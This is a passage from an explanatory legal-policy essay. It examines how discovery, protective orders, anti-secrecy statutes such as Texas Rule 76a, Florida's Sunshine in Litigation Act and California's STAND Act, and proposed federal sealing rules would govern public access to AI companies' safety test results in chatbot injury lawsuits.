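| An EU country applying the new directive | Probably, if their claim is plausible and the request is narrow | It depends on national law; the judge can restrict trade secrets even after the case | The court presumes the chatbot was defective, unless the company proves otherwise |
| England | Yes, if the tests are relevant and a reasonable search finds them | Only after use at a public hearing, or with permission | The judge can throw out the company's defence or hold it in contempt |
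| Ontario | Yes, if the tests are relevant | Only after someone files them or uses them in court, or with permission | The judge can throw out the company's defence or hold it in contempt |
| A US federal court | Yes, if the tests are relevant and the request is proportionate | Yes, unless a protective order forbids it, as one often does | The judge can order production, then impose penalties up to a default judgment |

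A reporter would have the most difficulty seeing the tests in much of continental Europe. In Germany, for example, people outside a case generally need the parties' consent or a legal interest of their own to read a civil court file. They can attend public hearings and read the judgment, but these might mention the tests only briefly.

The parents may also be able to use American discovery without suing in America. Under a US law known as section 1782, a federal judge can order a company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit. If the chatbot maker is based in San Francisco, the parents could ask the federal court there for the tests and use them in Berlin or Warsaw. The judge can refuse, and is more likely to if the company is already a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can order disclosure itself, though this reason is weaker if that court has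 little power to do so. The judge could also issue a protective order that stops the parents from publishing the tests, even if the tests help them win their case.

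## Laws and proposals that limit secrecy where public safety is at stake

A family that obtains an AI company's safety tests, through a lawsuit in San Francisco or under section 1782 for a case abroad, may still be barred by a court order from warning anyone. Several American states have tried to prevent this when a product is dangerous, with laws that limit what a judge may keep secret, what the two sides may agree to keep secret, or both.

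### How the main laws work

The Texas Supreme Court adopted one of the broadest of these rules, Rule 76a, in 1990. It presumes court records are open to the public. A judge may seal a record only if a "specific, serious and substantial interest" clearly outweighs both that presumption and any probable harm sealing would do to public health or safety, and no less restrictive measure would protect that interest.

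The rule is unusual because it treats some unfiled papers as court records. These include discovery material about matters with "a probable adverse effect upon the general public health or safety" and private settlement agreements that restrict disclosure of such matters. The rule excludes any mention of money in those agreements.

Before sealing a record, a Texas judge must normally give at least 14 days' notice and hold a public hearing in which anyone may take part. But in *General Tire v. Kepple* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court weakened the rule for unfiled discovery by holding that the judge need not consider whether the material affects public safety unless a party or an outsider raises the point. Both sides often want a protective order, and outsiders can't read the documents, so there may be nobody to raise it.

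Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, also from 1990, bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard or information that would help people protect themselves from it. Contract clauses that conceal either are void. A public hazard is a product, procedure, person or other "instrumentality" that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Any "substantially affected" person, including a journalist, can challenge the secrecy. If the company objects to disclosure, the judge reads the material privately and releases only the part that is useful to the public. Montana passed its own anti-secrecy law in 2005 and named it after Gus Barber.

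Washington State's product-hazard law restricts secrecy clauses in settlements but does not limit protective orders. It applies when someone claims that a product or toxic substance injured them and puts others at risk of similar injury. A secrecy clause in the settlement is then enforceable only if a judge finds, based on evidence, that it serves the public interest.

The federal court in South Carolina has the simplest rule. Since 2002 it has refused to seal any settlement agreement filed with it. Joseph Anderson, the judge who championed the rule, later told a Senate hearing that cases had continued to settle. But parties can avoid the rule by not filing their agreement, so his testimony is weak evidence that cases would still settle if secrecy were unavailable.

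Members of Congress have proposed a national law, also called the Sunshine in Litigation Act, since the 1990s. Grossman (2008), in *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation revised in 2009, describes that year's version. Before approving secrecy, a federal judge would have to find one of two things:

- The order would not restrict information "relevant to the protection of public health or safety".
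- A specific and substantial interest in confidentiality outweighs the public's interest in learning about potential hazards, and the order is no broader than necessary.

The bill would also have stopped federal courts from enforcing an order or agreement that kept information from a government agency. That provision alone would have let the Meltons, whose daughter died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, take their evidence to the road safety agency.

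The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version in 2011, but the full Senate never voted on it. A House version introduced in 2017 also failed. The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Civil Rules heard about pending legislation in October 2025, and its *Minutes* (2025) name two bills, both about who pays for lawsuits.

| Law | What triggers it | What it covers | Who can invoke it | Main exemptions |
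|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Rule 76a | A court filing, or unfiled papers about a probable danger to the public | Filings, some discovery and some settlements | Anyone | Settlement amounts; discovery in lawsuits brought to protect trade secrets |
| Florida's act | Something that has caused injury and is likely to cause more | Court orders and private contracts at any stage | Any substantially affected person | Trade secrets unrelated to the hazard |
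| Washington's law | An injury claim over a product or substance that allegedly endangers others | Settlement terms, but not protective orders during the case | The parties and outsiders | Secrecy that a judge finds to be in the public interest |
| South Carolina's federal rule | Filing a settlement agreement | Filed settlements only | The judge applies it automatically | Every agreement that stays out of court |
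| Federal bill (not law) | Information relevant to health or safety | Discovery, filings and settlements in federal court | The judge must apply it, even if both sides want secrecy | Confidentiality that outweighs the public's interest |

Federal courts generally follow their own rules on discovery and sealing, even when they sit in Texas or Florida, so Texas's Rule 76a doesn't apply to xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. Florida's act probably didn't control the court file in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI either, but it could still affect her settlement. If Florida law governs that contract, any clause that stops her from describing a continuing danger to children might be void, though she would have to risk the settlement money to find out.

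California, where many of the ChatGPT injury cases are, has considered such laws more than once. A bill from the 2017–18 session, summarised by LegiPlex, would have barred both agreements and court orders that kept dangers to public health or safety secret. In 2022, Senate Bill 1149 proposed similar limits for defective products and environmental hazards, with exceptions for trade secrets and some medical and personal information, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Consumer Reports' *California moves closer to ending dangerous "secret settlements"* reported that the bill had passed the state Senate. Neither bill became law.

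### Three AI documents under three tests

The differences in wording matter most for AI when nobody has been hurt yet. Imagine that a mother sues an AI company over her son's suicide and receives three documents in discovery:

1. A test report in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm in 15 of 200 conversations.
2. An evaluation which found that the same model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It was in the same launch file as the first report.
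3. The source code of the filter that should have caught the dangerous conversations.

The company wants an order keeping all three secret.

Florida's act fits the self-harm report best, but the mother still faces two problems. The company will deny that the chatbot caused her son's death, so the judge has to assess the main dispute before trial. The company may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and could then argue that the model is no longer "likely to cause injury". She could reply that the new model has the same fault, but she would need its test results to show this.

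The weapon evaluation would probably stay secret in Florida. Her lawyer could argue that the suicide already makes the chatbot a public hazard, so the act covers any information about it. But the act concerns information about the hazard that caused injury, and this model has never helped anyone make a weapon. The evaluation would clearly qualify only after a weapon made with the model's help had injured someone.

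This gap mattered less for the products that lawmakers had in mind. By the time the Aleksich family sued Remington in 1991, the rifle had already shot people in a series of similar accidents. But AI companies test for disasters that have never happened, and their most important results may be about those disasters.

The Texas rule does not require a past injury, but it covers unfiled discovery only if the discovery concerns a *probable* harm. Suppose the evaluation implies a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to kill 10,000 people, for an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. A faulty heater that is almost certain to kill two people a year has a lower expected toll, but a judge would find it much easier to call its harm probable. If the mother's lawyer attaches the evaluation to a motion, the harm no longer has to be probable, because the presumption of openness applies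 to the evaluation as it does to any other filing.

The federal bill would clearly cover the evaluation, since the bill refers to "potential" hazards. The judge would then have to weigh disclosure against confidentiality. Any usable weapon instructions should stay secret under all three tests. In Florida, for example, publishing them would not help people protect themselves.

| Document | Florida's act | Texas Rule 76a | Federal bill |
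|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm test results | Open, if the judge finds that the chatbot has caused injury and is likely to cause more | Probably open, filed or not | Open, unless the company shows a stronger interest in confidentiality |
| Weapon evaluation | Probably secret until someone is injured | Uncertain if unfiled; mostly open once filed | Covered, with dangerous details removed |
| Source code | Secret, except any part useful to the public in understanding the hazard | Probably secret, because the company can explain the fault without it | Probably secret, for the same reason |

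Lawmakers could close the gap in Florida's law by covering a product that "has caused, or on credible evidence could cause, death or serious injury". That might be too broad for AI. Testers who try hard enough can usually get a model to do something dangerous, so almost every safety test would count as such evidence, and companies might respond by running fewer tests.

A narrower trigger could use the risk thresholds that SB 53, California's law on the largest AI models, already requires developers to describe publicly. If an evaluation showed that a model had crossed one, no court order or settlement could keep the result from a regulator. But each company chooses its own thresholds and might set them higher to avoid disclosure.

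### Few proposals are written for AI

Few proposals specifically address secrecy in AI lawsuits. AI bills have mostly dealt with what developers must publish or report, and with employees who want to speak up. Proposals to reform court secrecy have mostly covered products in general or sexual misconduct. A parent who settles with a chatbot company therefore depends on laws that weren't designed for AI cases.

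Researchers and volunteers keep public lists of AI incidents and lawsuits, but they compile them largely from press reports and court filings. If a company settles a claim before anyone sues, these lists will usually miss it. A compulsory register could record the model, the date, the type of injury and whether the company paid, without naming the family. It would build on the reports that manufacturers of some consumer products must already file after three settlements. If 40 families had made similar claims about one model, the register would show it, but someone would still need the documents to find out whether the company had known of the fault.

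### How often lawyers use the state laws

Reliable counts of how often lawyers invoke the Texas and Florida laws are hard to find. In Texas, notices of sealing hearings go to the clerk of the state's Supreme Court, so a researcher could count the formal requests. That count would miss every case in which the lawyers agreed on secrecy and nobody mentioned public safety.

FindLaw's undated article *Confidential Settlements Should Be Banned in California* credits Florida's act with preventing cigarette companies from hiding documents when the state sued them in the 1990s. The act may well have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because leaks and other states' lawsuits were exposing the industry's documents in the same years.

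The two laws have been in force for 36 years, and lawyers in both states still settle cases. That would be good evidence that openness does no harm if lawyers regularly followed the laws, but it shows very little if they mostly ignore them. The best evidence on what happens when a state restricts secrecy comes from a different kind of case.

### The study of California's STAND Act

In 2015 the film producer Harvey Weinstein, who had sexually assaulted Ambra Battilana Gutierrez, paid her $1 million for her silence. He went on to assault other women. After this and similar stories came out, California passed the Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure (STAND) Act in 2018. The law stops the parties to a lawsuit over sexual assault, harassment or sex discrimination from using a settlement to hide the facts. They may still keep the amount secret, and the victim may ask to keep her identity secret.

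Critics, including some victims' lawyers, confidently predicted that laws like this would discourage settlements. Gloria Allred said that defendants often refuse to settle without confidentiality. Mike Delikat, who defends employers, saw "really no middle ground" because a defendant would pay only if the victim kept quiet. If they were right, cases should have taken longer, or victims should have stopped suing because nobody would pay them.

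Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues tested these predictions in *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (2025) with more than 250,000 case filings from the Los Angeles County Superior Court. They used software to help classify the cases and interviewed two dozen practitioners. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how the affected cases changed after the law with how similar, unaffected cases changed over the same period.

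The comparison matters because the number of lawsuits can change for reasons other than the law. If harassment filings rose from 100 a month to 112 after the law, while other employment filings rose from 200 to 224, both rose by 12%, so the law probably made no difference. If harassment filings instead fell to 90, that would be 22 fewer than the expected 112, and the law might have deterred about a fifth of the people who would have sued.

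The researchers found no sharp rise or fall in filings after the STAND Act, and cases did not become significantly longer or more intense. The employment lawyers they interviewed did not think settlement payments had fallen, but this evidence is weaker because lawyers could easily miss a drop of 10%. The researchers also describe a "liberation effect", in which victims felt better because they were free to talk about what had happened to them.

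Engstrom and colleagues consider several reasons for the lack of change. Some lawyers may have ignored the law or found ways around it. Some defendants may have fought harder while others settled sooner, cancelling each other out. The law is also a compromise, since the amount and the victim's name can stay secret. And settling may still be better than a trial, which would make the facts public anyway.

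That last reason should apply to AI companies too. In the earlier bargaining example, a company faced a claim worth $2 million and expected to lose another $5 million if a damaging safety test became public. If a law stopped the company from buying silence, going to trial wouldn't prevent the $5 million loss, because the plaintiff could show the test to the jury. The company would still have a reason to settle, to avoid legal costs. But it would pay about $2 million instead of $4.75 million, so critics could be right that some plaintiffs would receive less.

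Product cases also differ from sexual misconduct cases in ways that limit what one can predict from the study. A harassment victim already knows most of what she would disclose, whereas a grieving parent may know what a chatbot told her son but not what the company's tests found. The STAND Act does not address the protective orders that cover such tests. An AI company with millions of users may also expect far more follow-on claims than an employer does, and so have more to lose from disclosure.

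Such a law could also lead defendants to settle earlier. The STAND Act applies only once someone has filed a claim with a court or an agency, so a defendant can still pay for silence before then. Under a similar law for AI, a company might offer families large sums to settle before they sued. The STAND study offers some reassurance, since a strong shift toward earlier settlements should have reduced filings in Los Angeles, but an AI company would have more reason to settle early.

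*Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), from Stanford's Rhode Center, whose directors co-wrote the study, says academics still don't know how many claims end in secrecy agreements or what those agreements usually contain. Any prediction about AI settlements is therefore partly a guess.

Congress has used a gentler method to discourage secrecy in sexual harassment settlements. Since 2017, companies have been unable to deduct these settlements from their taxable income if they include a nondisclosure agreement. If the same rule applied to product hazards, a company could still keep the $4.75 million settlement in the example secret, but it would owe about $1 million more in tax at the 21% federal corporate rate. Some tax lawyers doubt that the harassment rule has much effect, because the parties can try to avoid it by stating in the agreement that none of the money is for harassment.

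### What opponents say

Judges have objected most strongly to the extra work. Mark Kravitz, a federal judge who led the civil rules committee, warned that the Sunshine in Litigation Act would impose "intolerable burdens". He said judges would have to search "truckloads" of documents for anything relevant to safety, delaying other cases. Grossman adds that a judge can't be expected to recognise the crucial document at the start of a case, before understanding what the case is about.

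This was a fair criticism of the 2009 bill, which required judges to make findings before issuing any protective order, even in a contract dispute. The 2011 version applied only if the complaint or the company's answer stated facts relevant to public health or safety. A better law would also make the company justify only the confidentiality labels that someone challenges, so a judge might read 200 safety reports instead of five million files.

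The second objection is that openness would expose the people the law should protect. A woman who says a contraceptive device made her infertile may have to disclose her sexual history in discovery, and that history could be relevant to public health. Grossman argues some people in her position would decide not to sue. The risk is at least as serious for someone whose evidence is a year of private conversations with a chatbot. But a law can treat a person's secrets differently from a company's. California's failed bill exempted some medical and personal information, and a judge can usually remove a name without hiding what the product did.

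Business groups argue that these laws would make companies settle less often. Skadden's *California Bill Would Prohibit Settlement Agreements Keeping Certain Information Secret* (2022) reports that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Senate Bill 1149 partly because it would discourage efficient settlements, even of weak claims. The STAND Act study is the best available response to this argument, despite the limits already described. The concern about weak claims is more persuasive. A company may sensibly pay $50,000 to end a baseless lawsuit that would cost $300,000 to defend, and a public settlement could attract more such lawsuits. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the amount secret, which most of these laws allow.

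Grossman also objects that the bill would favor plaintiffs' lawyers, who could search a company's files for material to use in other cases or threaten publicity to force a quick payment. A lawyer might even refuse a good early offer in the hope of finding something useful for her next client. That conflict of interest is real, but the present system creates the opposite one, because a lawyer paid a share of the settlement earns more when her client accepts extra money for confidentiality.

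Arthur Miller, the law professor who defended court secrecy in the 1990s, worried that judges would respond to limits on secrecy by allowing less discovery. They might refuse a request if that was easier than protecting the documents, and one plaintiff would then lose evidence for the sake of a "hypothetical subsequent litigant". A judge who followed the discovery rules should not do this, since the plaintiff's need for the evidence would be the same as before. In AI cases, the later litigants are often not hypothetical. Lawyers in the San Francisco proceeding expected 50 or more.

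Finally, some opponents say a new law is unnecessary. Heritage argues that expert agencies already investigate dangers and require companies to disclose them. That argument is stronger for cars and medicines than for chatbots, which no federal agency has clear power to recall. Others say that judges already protect the public. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, told the civil rules committee in 2021 that federal courts grant sealing orders "sparingly". In 2019 Judge Richard Story, speaking for the federal judiciary's policymaking body, told Congress that courts take care to seal only what must be sealed.

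Engstrom quotes both assurances in her proposal for a new federal rule and answers them with the Stanford-led team's data on how readily judges seal records. She also cites a case in which the trial court let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but they tried to protect only one page when they had to defend the secrecy on appeal.

### A national rule on sealing

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require good cause for protective orders but set no test for sealing court records. Reformers have spent six years trying to add one. A sealing rule would not affect discovery material that nobody files or settlements that stay out of court, but it could apply in every federal court without an act of Congress.

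*Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2025) describes a rule that the law professor Eugene Volokh and two civil liberties groups proposed in August 2020. It would have required judges to wait seven days before granting a request to seal, and clerks to open sealed records six months after the case ended. The committee agreed that improper sealing was an important concern but doubted that it was common enough to need a national rule.

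A subcommittee drafted an amendment under which a protective order would not in itself be a reason to seal a court filing. It also tried to write a rule on when a judge may allow sealing. Both were hard to write because the appeals courts describe the public's right of access in different words, and the drafters did not want to change that right by accident. The work then paused while court administrators ran a separate project on sealed documents.

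In 2025 two groups that support plaintiffs, the American Association for Justice and Public Justice, asked the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules to finish its work on sealing in their *Proposed Amendment to FRCP 5 (Filings Under Seal)*. Their letter said there was a "consensus" that sealing requires more than good cause, and the subcommittee cited this as a reason why no amendment was needed. On 24 October 2025 the full committee voted unanimously to drop the subject. According to the committee, its members thought that judges and lawyers already knew the difference between good cause and the stricter test for sealing.

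The Stanford-led study contradicts that belief. When judges named a test for sealing, they most often named good cause. Engstrom sent the committee these findings on 1 July 2026, with the text of a new Rule 5.3. It would work like this:

1. A party that wants to seal a filing must identify each passage, the interest at stake, the injury that disclosure would cause, and why a milder step would not be enough.
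2. The judge may agree only if a compelling interest outweighs public access, and may not seal a whole document if redaction would do.
3. Neither the other side's consent nor a confidentiality label is sufficient.
4. The order must explain these points and state whether it expires.
5. Anyone may object or ask the court to unseal a record, without first applying to intervene.

The committee had worried that, under earlier proposals, a company that filed a document under temporary seal might be unable to withdraw it if the judge refused to keep it secret. Draft Rule 5.3 would fix this by giving the company seven days to withdraw the document or try again. That is fair to the company, but it could also keep the document from the public. A company that withdrew its own test report could no longer rely on it in that motion, though the family's lawyer could still file the report separately.

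Engstrom presents the rule as a way to make trial judges follow the law that appeals courts have already set. This is mostly accurate, but the draft appears to go further, because it covers every "filing made with the court", with no exception for papers attached to discovery disputes. The appeals courts for California and New York currently let judges seal those papers more easily. If an AI company's test results first appeared in a filing about a discovery dispute, the new rule would make them much harder to seal there. That would help the public, but it also gives some support to the committee's fear that the rule would change existing standards.

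Public Justice supported the proposal on 3 August, in *Support for Professor Freeman Engstrom's Suggestion for a New Federal Rule* (2026). Volokh endorsed Engstrom's version on 21 August. U.S. Courts lists it as one of at least 49 suggestions about the civil rules received in 2026. The committee met again in October. Law360's *6th Circ.'s Sutton Floats Class Action Limits At Judiciary Panel* mentions discussions of class actions, lawsuit financing and hard-to-access records in immigration cases, but not the sealing proposal. The proposal appears to be only a suggestion for now.

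Even a successful proposal would take years to become a rule. The committee has to publish a draft for comment, and then a second committee, the judiciary's policymaking body and the U.S. Supreme Court all have to approve it before it goes to Congress, which can block it. Amendments published in August 2025 are due to take effect in December 2027. If the committee published a sealing rule in August 2027, the same schedule would bring it into force in December 2029, when many of today's AI cases will probably be over.

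### Paying people to object

The rule is the first of three reforms in the Rhode Center's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026). The second addresses the lack of opposition to sealing requests. Courts could pay the legal fees of outsiders who successfully challenge a request, much as they sometimes reward people who object to a bad class-action settlement.

A non-profit that spent $20,000 on each challenge and won three out of four would now pay $80,000 for every four challenges. If it recovered its fees in the three it won, it would pay only $20,000 and could afford four times as many. A class action usually produces a fund from which a judge can pay an objector, but a sealing dispute does not, so the company that asked for secrecy would presumably have to pay. That might also discourage companies from making weak requests. Washington's product-hazard law already allows a judge to award legal fees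 to whichever side wins when an outsider challenges a secrecy clause. A newspaper that loses might therefore have to pay the company's lawyers, and a national version would work better if it protected people who objected in good faith from having to pay.

The centre's third proposal is to teach trial judges the correct test and have appeals courts spot-check their orders. Training costs little and needs no new law, but a judge with a heavy caseload may still sign an unopposed request without applying the test. Spot checks would give judges a better reason to apply it, and the samples could be small. If an appeals court picked 20 sealing orders at random and practice had not changed since the Stanford-led study, about 19 would lack the findings the law requires.
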